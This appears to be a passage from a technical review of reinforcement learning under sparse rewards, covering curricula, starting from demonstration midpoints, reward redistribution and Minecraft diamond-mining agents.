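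To complete half of all ten-step chains, the model has to get each step right about 93% of the time. Near that level, only one attempt in fifteen at the new step fails, and each update needs enough rollouts to include some of those failures. The number of rollouts needed per update therefore grows in proportion to the length of the chain, which is far better than exponential growth. In the same analysis, rewarding every correct step also leads to proportional growth.

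The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each depth in the chain has its own parameters, apart from a shared part for basic arithmetic, so practice at one depth cannot damage the skill specific to another. From the start, the model also has at least a fixed minimum chance of success at every new step, and it keeps what it learned earlier. Real networks share parameters throughout, and the phone-packing robot got worse at closing the box when it practised the early stages more often.

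The theory also predicts the wrong result for the even mixture of lengths. It implies that a model trained on the mixture should learn about five times more slowly than one trained on a curriculum, because only one update in five uses the length that the model is ready for. In the experiment, training on the mixture cut accuracy on chains of two from the untrained model's 35.06% to 12.66%, which slow learning can't explain.

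Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, state more generally that a curriculum helps only if all its stages together take less training than learning the full task directly. The saving is small if one step contains nearly all the difficulty. Suppose four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The full chain then needs about 1,500 rollouts per success, but the stage that introduces the fifth step still needs 1,000.

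### A graph search with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the case where *p* is zero. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch, and earned a reward only if the whole path was right.

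The model never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. Choosing a branch at random and copying it out correctly would have worked about once in ten attempts, so the model probably couldn't follow a long branch reliably, let alone search for the right one.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on these graphs:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It used only the outcome reward.
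- VinePPO, which assigns credit to individual steps of the model's reasoning.
- Progress rewards, which add a reward for each step that makes a separate helper policy more likely to succeed.
- Best-of-N training, which aims for at least one success among several attempts and so encourages variety.

All four methods stayed at zero. They did learn to solve graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the untrained model succeeded about 20% of the time, so the implementations worked. VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO on these graphs.

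VinePPO calculates its step rewards from the outcome reward, so they can't replace it when it is missing. To judge a step, VinePPO has the model try to finish the task three times from just before the step and three times from just after it. The step's credit is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. A correct step along the right branch therefore gets a credit of 0/3 − 0/3 = 0 if all six attempts fail.

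A helper policy that sometimes succeeds gets around this problem. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two helpers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the ten-branch graphs. The helpers' success rates changed after about 50% and 60% of the learner's steps, so the learner received frequent rewards. It still solved none of the graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the learner. A step can improve a helper's chances because the helper can continue from there, but this doesn't help a learner that can't.

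Best-of-N training also led to repeated characters, but for a different reason. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula gives failed attempts a very large weight, so the updates mostly pushed the model away from whatever it had just written. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the text stable and made the answers more varied, but none were correct.

The experiment didn't include a reward that checks the steps independently, such as one for each correct node on the path. Such a reward would contain information that the outcome reward lacks, as do the rewards for laser crossings and the checkable progress rewards that some designers give to command-line agents. The failure of VinePPO and the helpers is therefore only weak evidence about whether such a reward would work.

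Prakash and Buvanesh also ruled out worked examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines them with reinforcement learning. The method samples many answers to find the problems a model can't solve, gives the model a few worked solutions from a stronger one, and then returns to ordinary training with rewards. As a result, some groups of answers that had contained no successes gave a useful signal, and fewer problems were left unsolved with the same number of attempts.

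### Easier graphs that need the same skill

Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the training method but changed the data, replacing half of the ten-branch graphs with graphs that had five branches of five nodes. With Dr. GRPO and only the outcome reward, the model learned to solve the ten-branch graphs too.

Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten branches. With five branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never needed to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the data.

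Like the hard graphs, graphs with five branches of five nodes require the model to follow a branch to its end, return to the centre and try another. One of the helpers had practised only on these smaller graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the hard ones. The graphs it had practised on were therefore enough to teach the task, although its judgements of individual steps had taught the learner nothing.

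A designer often can't tell in advance which easy tasks require the right skill, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried an equal mixture of all four kinds of graph, including the two that had failed. The model learned to solve every kind. The evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, and the method needs an easier version of the task that the model can occasionally solve.

### When a curriculum helps

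The even mixture of graphs worked, but the even mixture of arithmetic chains made the model worse. The number of tasks per update may partly explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Prakash and Buvanesh used an effective batch size of 32, while Motwani and colleagues used one chain at a time.

A broader comparison suggests that the arithmetic result is the exception. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained several language models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems, either in order of difficulty or in random order, and found no consistent advantage for any ordering. On one type of word problem, their smallest Llama model started at 4% accuracy on the hardest level used in training and reached 94% with both easy-to-hard and random ordering. The two versions also did about equally well on harder problems that were not in the training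 data.

However, both versions included easy problems. The same model began at 59% on the easier levels, and the other models usually started higher. Mordig and colleagues found that order made little difference, but they didn't test whether the easy problems were necessary by training on the hardest problems alone. Their result fits the graph experiment, where the model needed suitable easy graphs but could get them in any order.

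Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed the difference mathematically. In their model, an agent learns to choose a number close to a target. With a dense reward, which improves steadily as the number gets closer, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so starting ten times farther away adds only a fixed amount of time. A curriculum therefore helps little.

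A sparse reward is noticeable only near the target. In the simplest case, learning time then grows roughly with the exponential of the squared distance between the starting point and the target, measured in units of the target's effective width. This width combines the size of the rewarded region with the spread of numbers the agent tries. Starting six widths away instead of four multiplies the learning time by roughly 9,000. The designer can avoid most of that delay by starting with a wider target and shrinking it as the agent improves.

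Adding a penalty for effort can prevent learning altogether. The agent then has two stable solutions, aiming for the target or doing almost nothing. If it starts near the second, it saves effort and rarely receives the reward that would draw it away. Vastola and colleagues call this quitting. A wide target removes the quitting solution for a while, and the curriculum works if the agent has moved far enough towards the target before that solution returns.

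Their agent takes a single action per rollout, so the analysis leaves out how to assign credit among many steps. It also leaves out value estimates, which would probably reduce some of the delay. It still explains why Mordig and colleagues could find no benefit from ordering tasks that already produced frequent rewards, while learning on the ten-branch graphs happened only with easier examples.

A model can also choose its own practice by concentrating on problems it still gets wrong. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that this can greatly reduce the extra computation required by a poor starting model. Suppose that model needs about 1,000 attempts per correct solution and the goal is an error rate of 1%. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary training needs computation proportional to 1,000 × 100 = 100,000, while adaptive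 practice needs computation proportional to 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. With adaptive practice, the poor starting model adds computation mainly at the start of training. If the starting model never produces a correct solution, the number of attempts needed is infinite, and choosing among the same problems doesn't help.

### How much an outcome reward can do alone

Outcome-only reward can work on long tasks if the model first has easier tasks it can succeed at. In the arithmetic chains and the graphs, the successful runs used no reward for individual steps and no learned judge of progress. Changing the practice tasks was enough, and on the graphs it worked where the more elaborate reward calculations had failed.

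Both tasks also suit an outcome reward unusually well, because the model has little chance of earning it after skipping a step. A wrong number early in an arithmetic chain nearly always makes the last number wrong, and the graph reward checks every node on the path. If the reward only checks that the drawer is shut, the model can skip earlier steps and still earn it, and a curriculum would not prevent this.

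The argument against outcome-only reward is that someone must supply the easier tasks and a way to check them. In the arithmetic experiment, this took almost no work because every problem came with an answer. But the final answer to a chain of three is also the third intermediate answer in a longer chain that begins the same way. Rewarding chains of one, then two, then three therefore gives the model much the same information as rewarding intermediate results, only at different times in training. For a robot, the designer would have to define success for each shortened task, which is most of the work of defining stage rewards. With a demonstration, the designer can avoid this work by keeping the original reward and starting rollouts near the demonstration's end, as researchers did with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and with block stacking.

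## Montezuma's Revenge and block stacking, practised from the middle of a demonstration

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding enemies and traps. The first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player must go down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of these five moves, as with the five stages of the drawer task. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

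The game also rewards later items, so its reward isn't strictly late-only, but the gaps between rewards are long. Salimans and Chen overcame these gaps by starting the agent from points in one recording of successful play. They left the game's reward unchanged.

### From the key back to the first ladder

The researchers recorded the demonstration themselves, with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The demonstration lasts about 15 minutes and scores 71,500 points. Training starts near the end of the demonstration, with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel. A rollout succeeds if the agent scores at least as much as the demonstrator did from the same starting point. Once 20% of rollouts succeed, the starting point moves slightly earlier, and this repeats until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

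The agent first starts right in front of the first key, where it needs only one jump to reach it. Later it starts halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. From each new starting point it has to learn only a short new piece, because it can already play most of what follows.

Salimans and Chen measured how much this method speeds up learning on a row of *N* states, much like Park and colleagues' combination lock. A wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2^*N* random steps to find the reward, or about a million for 20 states. An agent that starts near the end and works backwards needs on the order of *N* steps to learn the right action in each state, so the total grows with *N*², which is 400 for 20 states. Their measurements showed the same exponential and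 quadratic growth.

Training on gradually longer arithmetic chains gave a similar saving, but here every rollout runs to the real end of the task, so the original reward still works.

The agent was free to improve on the recording because nothing in this method trains it to copy the demonstrator. Before each rollout, the program replays a short stretch of the recording to fill the agent's memory, and training ignores that stretch. The agent reached 74,500 points, partly by collecting more diamonds than the demonstrator. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen hadn't known about. The best earlier score in their comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos.

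The high score depends on nearly undisturbed play. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen couldn't check how much the result varies between runs. On two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, they found no settings that got the agent through the whole curriculum.

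Practising from the middle of a demonstration leaves the reward unchanged, so any gaps in the reward remain. A robot rewarded only when a drawer is shut could still shut it without putting the object inside.

### Random, scheduled and adaptive starting points

In 2016, Hosu and Rebedea had already started Atari rollouts from random points in human play. Salimans and Chen write that moving the starting point gradually was "vitally important" for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried moving it on a fixed schedule, and found that adjusting it to the agent's success was crucial on difficult games. They give no scores for random starts or the fixed schedule.

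*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) compared random starts with a fixed schedule. In its mazes, the agent started fewer than 4 steps from the end of the demonstration for the first 350 rounds of training, then 4 to 7 steps away for the next 350, and so on in widening windows until it started at the beginning. The method needs only the situations in the demonstration, not the actions.

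In the mazes, random starts worked about as well as Backplay. When the demonstrations followed the shortest path, Backplay came within five steps of that path in all 100 mazes, and random starts did so in 91. When the demonstrations were five steps longer than the shortest path, random starts succeeded in 98 mazes and Backplay in 94. Agents that always started at the beginning learned no useful policy.

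The results were very different in Pommerman, a four-player game in which players lay bombs and try to be the last one alive. A game can last 800 steps. When only winning was rewarded, agents learned almost nothing from random starts or from the beginning, while Backplay learned to defeat the program that had supplied the demonstrations. After practice on 100 maps, it won 416 of 1,000 games against three copies of that program on ten new maps. If four copies played each other, each would win about 20% of the games, and the rest would be draws.

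Resnick and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests why the demonstration's length matters. The most useful starting point is just beyond what the agent has learned. If the demonstration has *M* steps, a random start lands there about once in *M* tries, so random starts need roughly *M* times as many trials as a moving start. That is practical in a short maze, but much less so in an 800-step game.

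Resnick and colleagues disagree with Salimans and Chen about how to move the starting point. They also tried waiting for the agent to reach a set success rate, which worked but was too slow. In their experience, moving the starting point too soon did harm, while moving it too late only slowed training. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Salimans and Chen required success in only 20% of rollouts, so their agent never had to master a starting point before moving on. Their game was also much longer, which would make a good schedule harder to set by hand.

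### Stacking blocks

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, had earlier combined restarts with several other uses of demonstrations. A simulated robot arm had to stack blocks scattered on a table into towers. The first block was already in position, so a tower of six took five placements, and the arm had 250 actions to make them. A person recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality.

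The learning method trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. It stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. Nair and colleagues added the demonstrations in three ways:

- Each update used 1,024 of the robot's own steps and 128 from the demonstrations. The value network could therefore learn about tall towers before the robot had built any.
- A behaviour-cloning term penalised the squared difference between the robot's action and the demonstrator's.
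- A filter switched this penalty off wherever the value network rated the robot's own action at least as highly, so that the robot could become better than the demonstrator.

They also relabelled the robot's rollouts, storing each one a second time as if the final position of the blocks had been the goal. In some versions, a portion of the rollouts started from a random moment in a random demonstration. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The robot earned the sparse reward only when every block was in place, while the step reward rose with each block in place.

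| Tower | Reward | Cloning alone | Full method, no restarts | Full method with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | Sparse | 65 | 99 | 97 |
| 3 blocks | Sparse | 1 | 99 | 89 |
| 4 blocks | Sparse | not reported | 1 | 54 |
| 4 blocks | Step | 0 | 91 | 73 |
| 5 blocks | Step | not reported | 49 | 50 |
| 6 blocks | Step | not reported | 4 | 32 |

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning also gave 1% on three blocks. The value network was still untrained, and its poor estimates destroyed the cloned policy almost immediately.

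Keeping the cloning term throughout training made the largest difference on long tasks. Without it, the robot took about twice as long to learn towers of three and never completed taller ones. On four blocks with the step reward, it added one block and stopped, because placing another might knock the tower over and lose the reward already earned. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. Without the relabelled goals, the robot never built a tower of three.

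Restarts improved results on the hardest towers but worsened them on the easier ones. Nair and colleagues think that restarts make the robot less likely to stop early, because it regularly encounters tall towers and their higher rewards. But restarts also shift practice towards late situations and push the value estimates too high, which hurts performance when the robot could have learned the whole task without them. The evidence for the tallest towers is thin, with two training runs per version for four and five blocks and only one for six.

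These random restarts helped, unlike those in Pommerman. A tower of six blocks takes only five placements, so about one restart in five should fall during the last placement. The cloning term also guided the robot at every point in the task.

### Restoring a situation

All of these methods have to restore a recorded situation. A game emulator or a simulator can do this exactly, but with a real robot, someone would have to rebuild the half-finished tower by hand. The phone-packing robot avoided this by practising inside a learned world model. *RMTL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, needs no recording. It starts the gripper near the object and widens the range of starting positions over five levels, moving to the next level only when the robot reliably solves the current one.

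Restart points can also come from the learner's own runs. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained agents for a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions. Their program recreates any earlier situation by starting the game with the same random seed and repeating every action up to that point. About half of the rollouts restart from such situations, with the most practice given to the parts of the game where full runs are lost most often. Focusing practice this way, rather than spreading it equally across situations, raised one character's win rate by an average of 3.6 percentage points over three pairs of training runs. For another character, the effect was small and changed direction between runs.

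Chen and Xie also show why practising where most runs fail can be a mistake. Suppose a run must pass two stages, with success rates of 60% and 50%. Raising the second stage's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to overall success, while the same increase at the first adds only 0.5, even though the first stage ends 40% of all runs and the second ends 30%.

### Solutions that get shorter

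A half-finished written solution is easy to restore, because the text so far is all a language model needs to continue. A designer can give the model the first part of a correct solution and let it write the rest. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called AdaBack, which adjusts the starting point separately for each problem.

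Suppose AdaBack shows the model 60% of a solution. The model tries several times to complete it, and a check scores the final results. If the average reward reaches a set threshold, the next share shown is a random one between 0 and 60%. If not, it is between 60% and the current upper limit. The model therefore sees less of a solution as it improves, and the help can end much sooner on an easy problem than on a hard one. Occasionally AdaBack shows nothing, so that the model also practises the full task.

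Amani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task that random guessing almost never solves. The model reads 16 binary digits and writes 16 pairs of digits. The first digit of each pair can be either 0 or 1. The second must be 1 if the sum of the matching input digit, the pair's first digit and the previous pair's second digit is odd, and 0 otherwise. A model that has learned only the format gets each pair right half the time, so it gets the whole answer right once in 65,536 attempts on average. If it is given the first 15 correct pairs, it succeeds half the time.

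The AdaBack experiment used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 worked examples. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. A model first trained to imitate the examples stayed at 0.1 under ordinary reinforcement learning. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. An earlier method called R3, which mixes partial solutions of all lengths from the start of training, reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. The moving start made a large difference here, as it had in Pommerman.

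The gains were smaller on real mathematics. A three-billion-parameter model trained with AdaBack solved 49.2% of double problems, each made by joining two school arithmetic problems, compared with 42.7% after cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning. On single problems, the model scored 73.3% with AdaBack, 72.7% with cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and 74.2% with R3. AdaBack did not help when the model soon learned to solve nearly all the practice problems through ordinary training. Amani and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues, in which moving the starting point backwards through solutions barely improved language models.

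*IRIS* (2026) uses a fixed schedule, much like Backplay's, for mathematical solutions. The model first completes nearly finished solutions, and each later stage gives it one fewer step.

### Whether the start has to move

Other recent methods for language models use partial solutions without shortening them gradually. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, chose 1,000 hard mathematics problems that a Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling until the model had solved each problem once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model then trained on both the 3,000 partial solutions and the 1,000 whole problems. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

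In a separate test, a model trained only on partial solutions still improved on whole problems. This couldn't happen in the row of *N* states, where Salimans and Chen assumed that learning about one state gives no information about another. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so practice in the middle of a solution can change how it begins one. The transfer took longer when the model practised only on nearly finished solutions.

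In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used one short opening from a human solution to each hard problem, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without it. They suggest that what the model learns carries over to problems without the opening because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so the model reworks parts of the opening and gets practice near the beginning. When they tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the opening, it solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

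Qu and colleagues also tried mixing in easier problems instead, but the model then solved fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. In the graph experiments, easy examples helped only if they required the right skill. With a partial solution, there is much less doubt about whether the model is practising the right skill, because it is still working on the hard problem itself.

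In *Where to Start, How to Move*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing the starting point for agents that use software tools. They replayed the opening of a successful run, then let the model finish the task and rewarded only the final result. The table gives the percentage of full tasks that models of three sizes later solved without help.

| Starting point in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
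|---|---|---|---|
| Always the beginning | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Moves earlier after success, later after failure | 23.3 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Random | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Chosen to give both successes and failures | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

Choosing starting points at random worked at least as well as the success-based rule. The best rule used past results from each starting point to favour those likely to produce groups with both successes and failures, the only groups GRPO can learn from. Kim and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

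### The demonstrator's route

An agent that starts from demonstrated situations does its early practice around the demonstrator's route, even when a better one exists. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the demonstration goes the long way through a basin, although there is a much shorter path from the start. They expect Backplay to do worse there than ordinary training because it spends most of its early practice inside the basin.

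In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in language-model agents that had to buy products in a simulated online shop. They had the model make eight short attempts from the same starting point and counted how many different situations it reached. As the starting point moved back along successful runs, the average fell from 4.08 to 2.21. Late in this stage, all eight attempts ended in the same situation in 46% of groups.

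Du and colleagues then added a second stage, in which the agent explored from the true beginning. The average rose to 6.68 before settling at 4.92. Backward training alone gave a success rate of 68.8%, and the second stage raised it to 74.7%. The rate reached 80.2% when they also gave separate credit for getting to a promising situation and for finishing from there.

A model can also stop using the demonstrated approach during backward training. On one of Setlur and colleagues' problems, more than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. Use of the theorem fell steadily during training, while another theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of attempts, became more common. The same change occurred when the model solved the problem from the beginning.

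## Mining a diamond in Minecraft with rewards for the steps on the way

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms every time, so an agent can practise along a single recorded route. Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, generates a new world for each attempt, so a route through one world is useless in the next. But the items a player has to make on the way to a diamond are the same in every world. Researchers have used the list of these items, or demonstrations that follow it, to reward an agent long before it finds a diamond.

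A player starts with nothing and hits a tree until it drops a log. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table, where the player builds a wooden pickaxe. The player uses it to dig cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can dig iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and ingots and sticks make an iron pickaxe. The player needs the iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, which lies deep underground. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get all twelve items.

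The game enforces most of this order, so skipped steps are a smaller problem here than with the drawer. An agent that never builds a furnace gets no iron ingots unless it finds some in a chest.

The main difficulty is that an untrained agent rewarded only for the diamond never earns that reward. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that an agent must attack a tree for 60 actions in a row to get one log. An agent that attacks at random half the time manages this about once in 10¹⁸ tries, and the log is only the first of the twelve items. Even an agent that found a diamond would learn little about how to get the log, because with the discount factor of 0.999 that Baker and colleagues used, a reward 24,000 actions away shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of its size.

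### Moving the final reward to the steps that earned it

One way to reward early steps is to divide up the final return. In RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a recurrent network, which reads a rollout one step at a time, to predict the return that the rollout will end with. Each step then earns the change in that prediction:

reward for step *t* = *g*(steps 1 to *t*) − *g*(steps 1 to *t* − 1)

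Here *g* is the predicted return. If picking up a key raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.7, the agent receives a reward of 0.6. Walking down an empty corridor doesn't change the prediction, so the agent receives nothing. In the sum of the rewards, the intermediate predictions cancel, and a correction at the end makes up any difference from the true return. Every rollout therefore has the same total reward as before, so the best policies are also the same.

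RUDDER moves the original reward, whereas potential-based shaping adds new rewards and leaves the original one at the end. With a perfect redistribution, the expected future reward after every step is zero. An action's value is then the average reward that directly follows it, up to an offset shared by all actions in that situation, and value estimates no longer have to spread backwards from the end. The predictor can be useful without being perfect, because errors shared by two consecutive predictions cancel out.

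But the predictor must learn from finished rollouts with both high and low returns. In the diamond task, a beginning agent gets a return of zero in every rollout. A network trained on those rollouts predicts zero after every step, so the difference between consecutive predictions is always zero.

### Lining up demonstrations like proteins

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) used the successful rollouts from human players and replaced the network with an alignment technique from biology. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters and insert gaps so that the parts shared across species line up. These parts often matter for the protein's function. Successful demonstrations also share their important events, even if the players wandered differently in between.

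The method has five steps:

1. Turn each demonstration into a sequence of events. An event is a type of change from one state to the next, such as gaining a plank. In Minecraft, automatic clustering produced 19 types, which correspond to changes in the player's inventory.
2. Choose scores for matching events. Two events of the same type score 1 divided by that type's frequency, so a type that makes up 5% of the events scores 20 and one that makes up half scores 2. Two different events get a constant score, usually a small negative number.
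3. Align the demonstrations. ClustalW, a program that biologists use for protein and DNA sequences, inserts gaps to make the total score as high as it can.
4. Summarise the alignment in a profile, a table that gives the score of each event type at each position.
5. Reward new rollouts. After each event, align the rollout so far with the profile and pay out the change in its score. A constant scales these payments so that they add up, on average, to the return of a demonstration. A correction at the end again brings the total to the original return.

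Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a chest, and earns one point at the end if the chest is open. In the demonstrations, the alignment score rises from 0 to 6 at the key and from 6 to 10 at the chest. The average return is 1, so the scaling constant is 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same as in the method.

| Rollout | Reward at the key | Reward at the chest | Correction at the end | Total |
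|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and opens the chest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the key but never opens the chest | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Opens the chest, but the clustering misses the key | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the third rollout, a poor choice of events delays part of the reward but doesn't change which behaviour is best. The table also shows that GRPO would gain nothing from any redistribution that preserves the total, because it scores a rollout by its total reward. Such a redistribution helps methods that use the reward at each step.

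Patil and colleagues tested the redistribution on a one-dimensional version of this task. They used a lenient standard, counting an important event as detected if its reward was above the average for the sequence. With two, five or ten training rollouts, the alignment detected 96% of the important events on average and RUDDER's network detected 46%. The network had too few examples, and they were all either expert successes or random failures.

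In Minecraft, they gave a reward only for the diamond, not the smaller rewards that the standard competition offers for items on the way. They aligned the ten shortest demonstrations that reached a diamond. Points in the resulting profile with a high redistributed reward became subgoals, which divided the task into 31 parts. A separate agent learned each part, first by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of that part, so it could improve even in rollouts that never got near a diamond. A main agent ran these agents in the order the alignment had found, but could depart from that order.

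The system mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. With 31 parts to complete, that rate requires about 80% success at each part. At 50% success per part, the system would mine a diamond about once in two billion attempts. The agents were weaker at the later parts, which had fewer demonstrations and which the agents had practiced less.

The order of steps came entirely from the demonstrations, which was the purpose of the method. The method depends on the players having followed a common strategy. If they didn't, the alignment contains no shared events, and the agent gets all its reward from the correction at the end, as it would with a late-only reward. Patil and colleagues also warn that alignments become unreliable with many more than 20 types of event.

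### Imitating videos, then earning each item

OpenAI's Video PreTraining used imitation on a much larger scale. Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, which show the screen but not the player's key presses. They also paid people to play for 1,962 hours while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not seen. They then used the network to label the web videos and trained a policy on the labeled videos by behavioral cloning.

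The cloned policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues trained it further to imitate videos of the first minutes of a new game. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds and two sticks, within ten minutes.

For this phase they wrote a table of rewards by working backwards through the recipes. A diamond pickaxe requires diamonds, diamonds require an iron pickaxe, and so on down to logs. The base reward was 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for items that need coal, 4 for iron items and 8 for diamond items. They divided each base reward by the quantity of that item a player needs, so each of three pieces of iron ore earned 4/3 and each of 20 planks earned 1/20. Without the division, the agent might have kept making planks and neglected the crafting table.

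Some of these rewards still encouraged bad habits. The fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the agent has a wooden pickaxe. But this leaves behind the crafting table, which the agent needs again to make a stone pickaxe.

| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| Random | Sticks now and then, but never logs reliably |
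| Cloned from the web videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Also cloned from early-game videos | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of attempts, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| The same, without a penalty for drifting from the cloned policy | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Rewarding every item was useless without the pretraining, because a random agent almost never reached even the first item. The pretraining alone was also not enough. No run combined pretraining with a reward for only the final pickaxe, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the rewards for earlier items. The designers took the order of those items from the game's recipes, and the agent learned how to carry out the steps from the videos.

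Paid players with the same goal and the same ten minutes made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts, found a diamond in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent found a diamond more often than the players did, but it made a diamond pickaxe in only about one in eight of the attempts in which it found a diamond, compared with four in five for the players.

### Forgetting the furnace while learning to chop wood

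The last row of the table shows a second problem with learning the late stages. The web videos include players smelting iron, so the cloned policy probably has some ability to use a furnace. But at the start of reinforcement learning, the agent spends its time on trees and planks. Each update for chopping wood changes the network that also contains the furnace skill, and no reward reinforces that skill because the agent hasn't reached a furnace yet. By the time the agent has iron ore, it may have lost the skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

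Baker and colleagues countered it by penalizing the policy in training as its action probabilities moved away from those of a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The penalty was proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty replaced the usual bonus for random actions, so where rewards gave no guidance, the agent tended to do what human players do.

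The comparison covers only situations that the agent visits, so it doesn't directly test the furnace skill until the agent reaches that step. Before then, it presumably preserves the skill by limiting how much the shared network changes. A strong penalty would also have stopped the agent from improving on the play in the videos, so Baker and colleagues reduced it slightly after every update, to about 14% of its original strength by the end of training.

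Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 attempts, and the agent learned only the four items it could already make before reinforcement learning. This fits the explanation, but Baker and colleagues didn't test the furnace skill separately, and they trained each version only once. The run without a penalty also used a lower learning rate, because it did even worse at the standard one. Something similar may have happened in the phone-packing robot's last stage.

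### Practice in an imagined game

DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) found diamonds without learning from human play. It learns a world model from its own experience and trains its policy on short sequences that the model generates. In each attempt, the agent earned one point the first time it obtained each of the twelve items, and it gained or lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health gained or lost. It could also see the largest quantity of each item it had held so far, which it needed in order to tell whether a log, for example, would still earn a point.

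All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Three other learning algorithms with the same rewards found none, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of attempts. The designers of a Minecraft competition chose the twelve items. The rewards didn't depend on the order in which the agent obtained the items, so only the game's recipes imposed an order.

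Dreamer 4, the system of Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, trained without playing the game, using only 2,541 hours of recordings by players OpenAI had paid. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. These imagined rollouts started from situations in the recordings, so the agent could practise mining iron without first cutting down a tree, much as in methods that start an agent partway through a demonstration. A penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy of the one learned by imitation.

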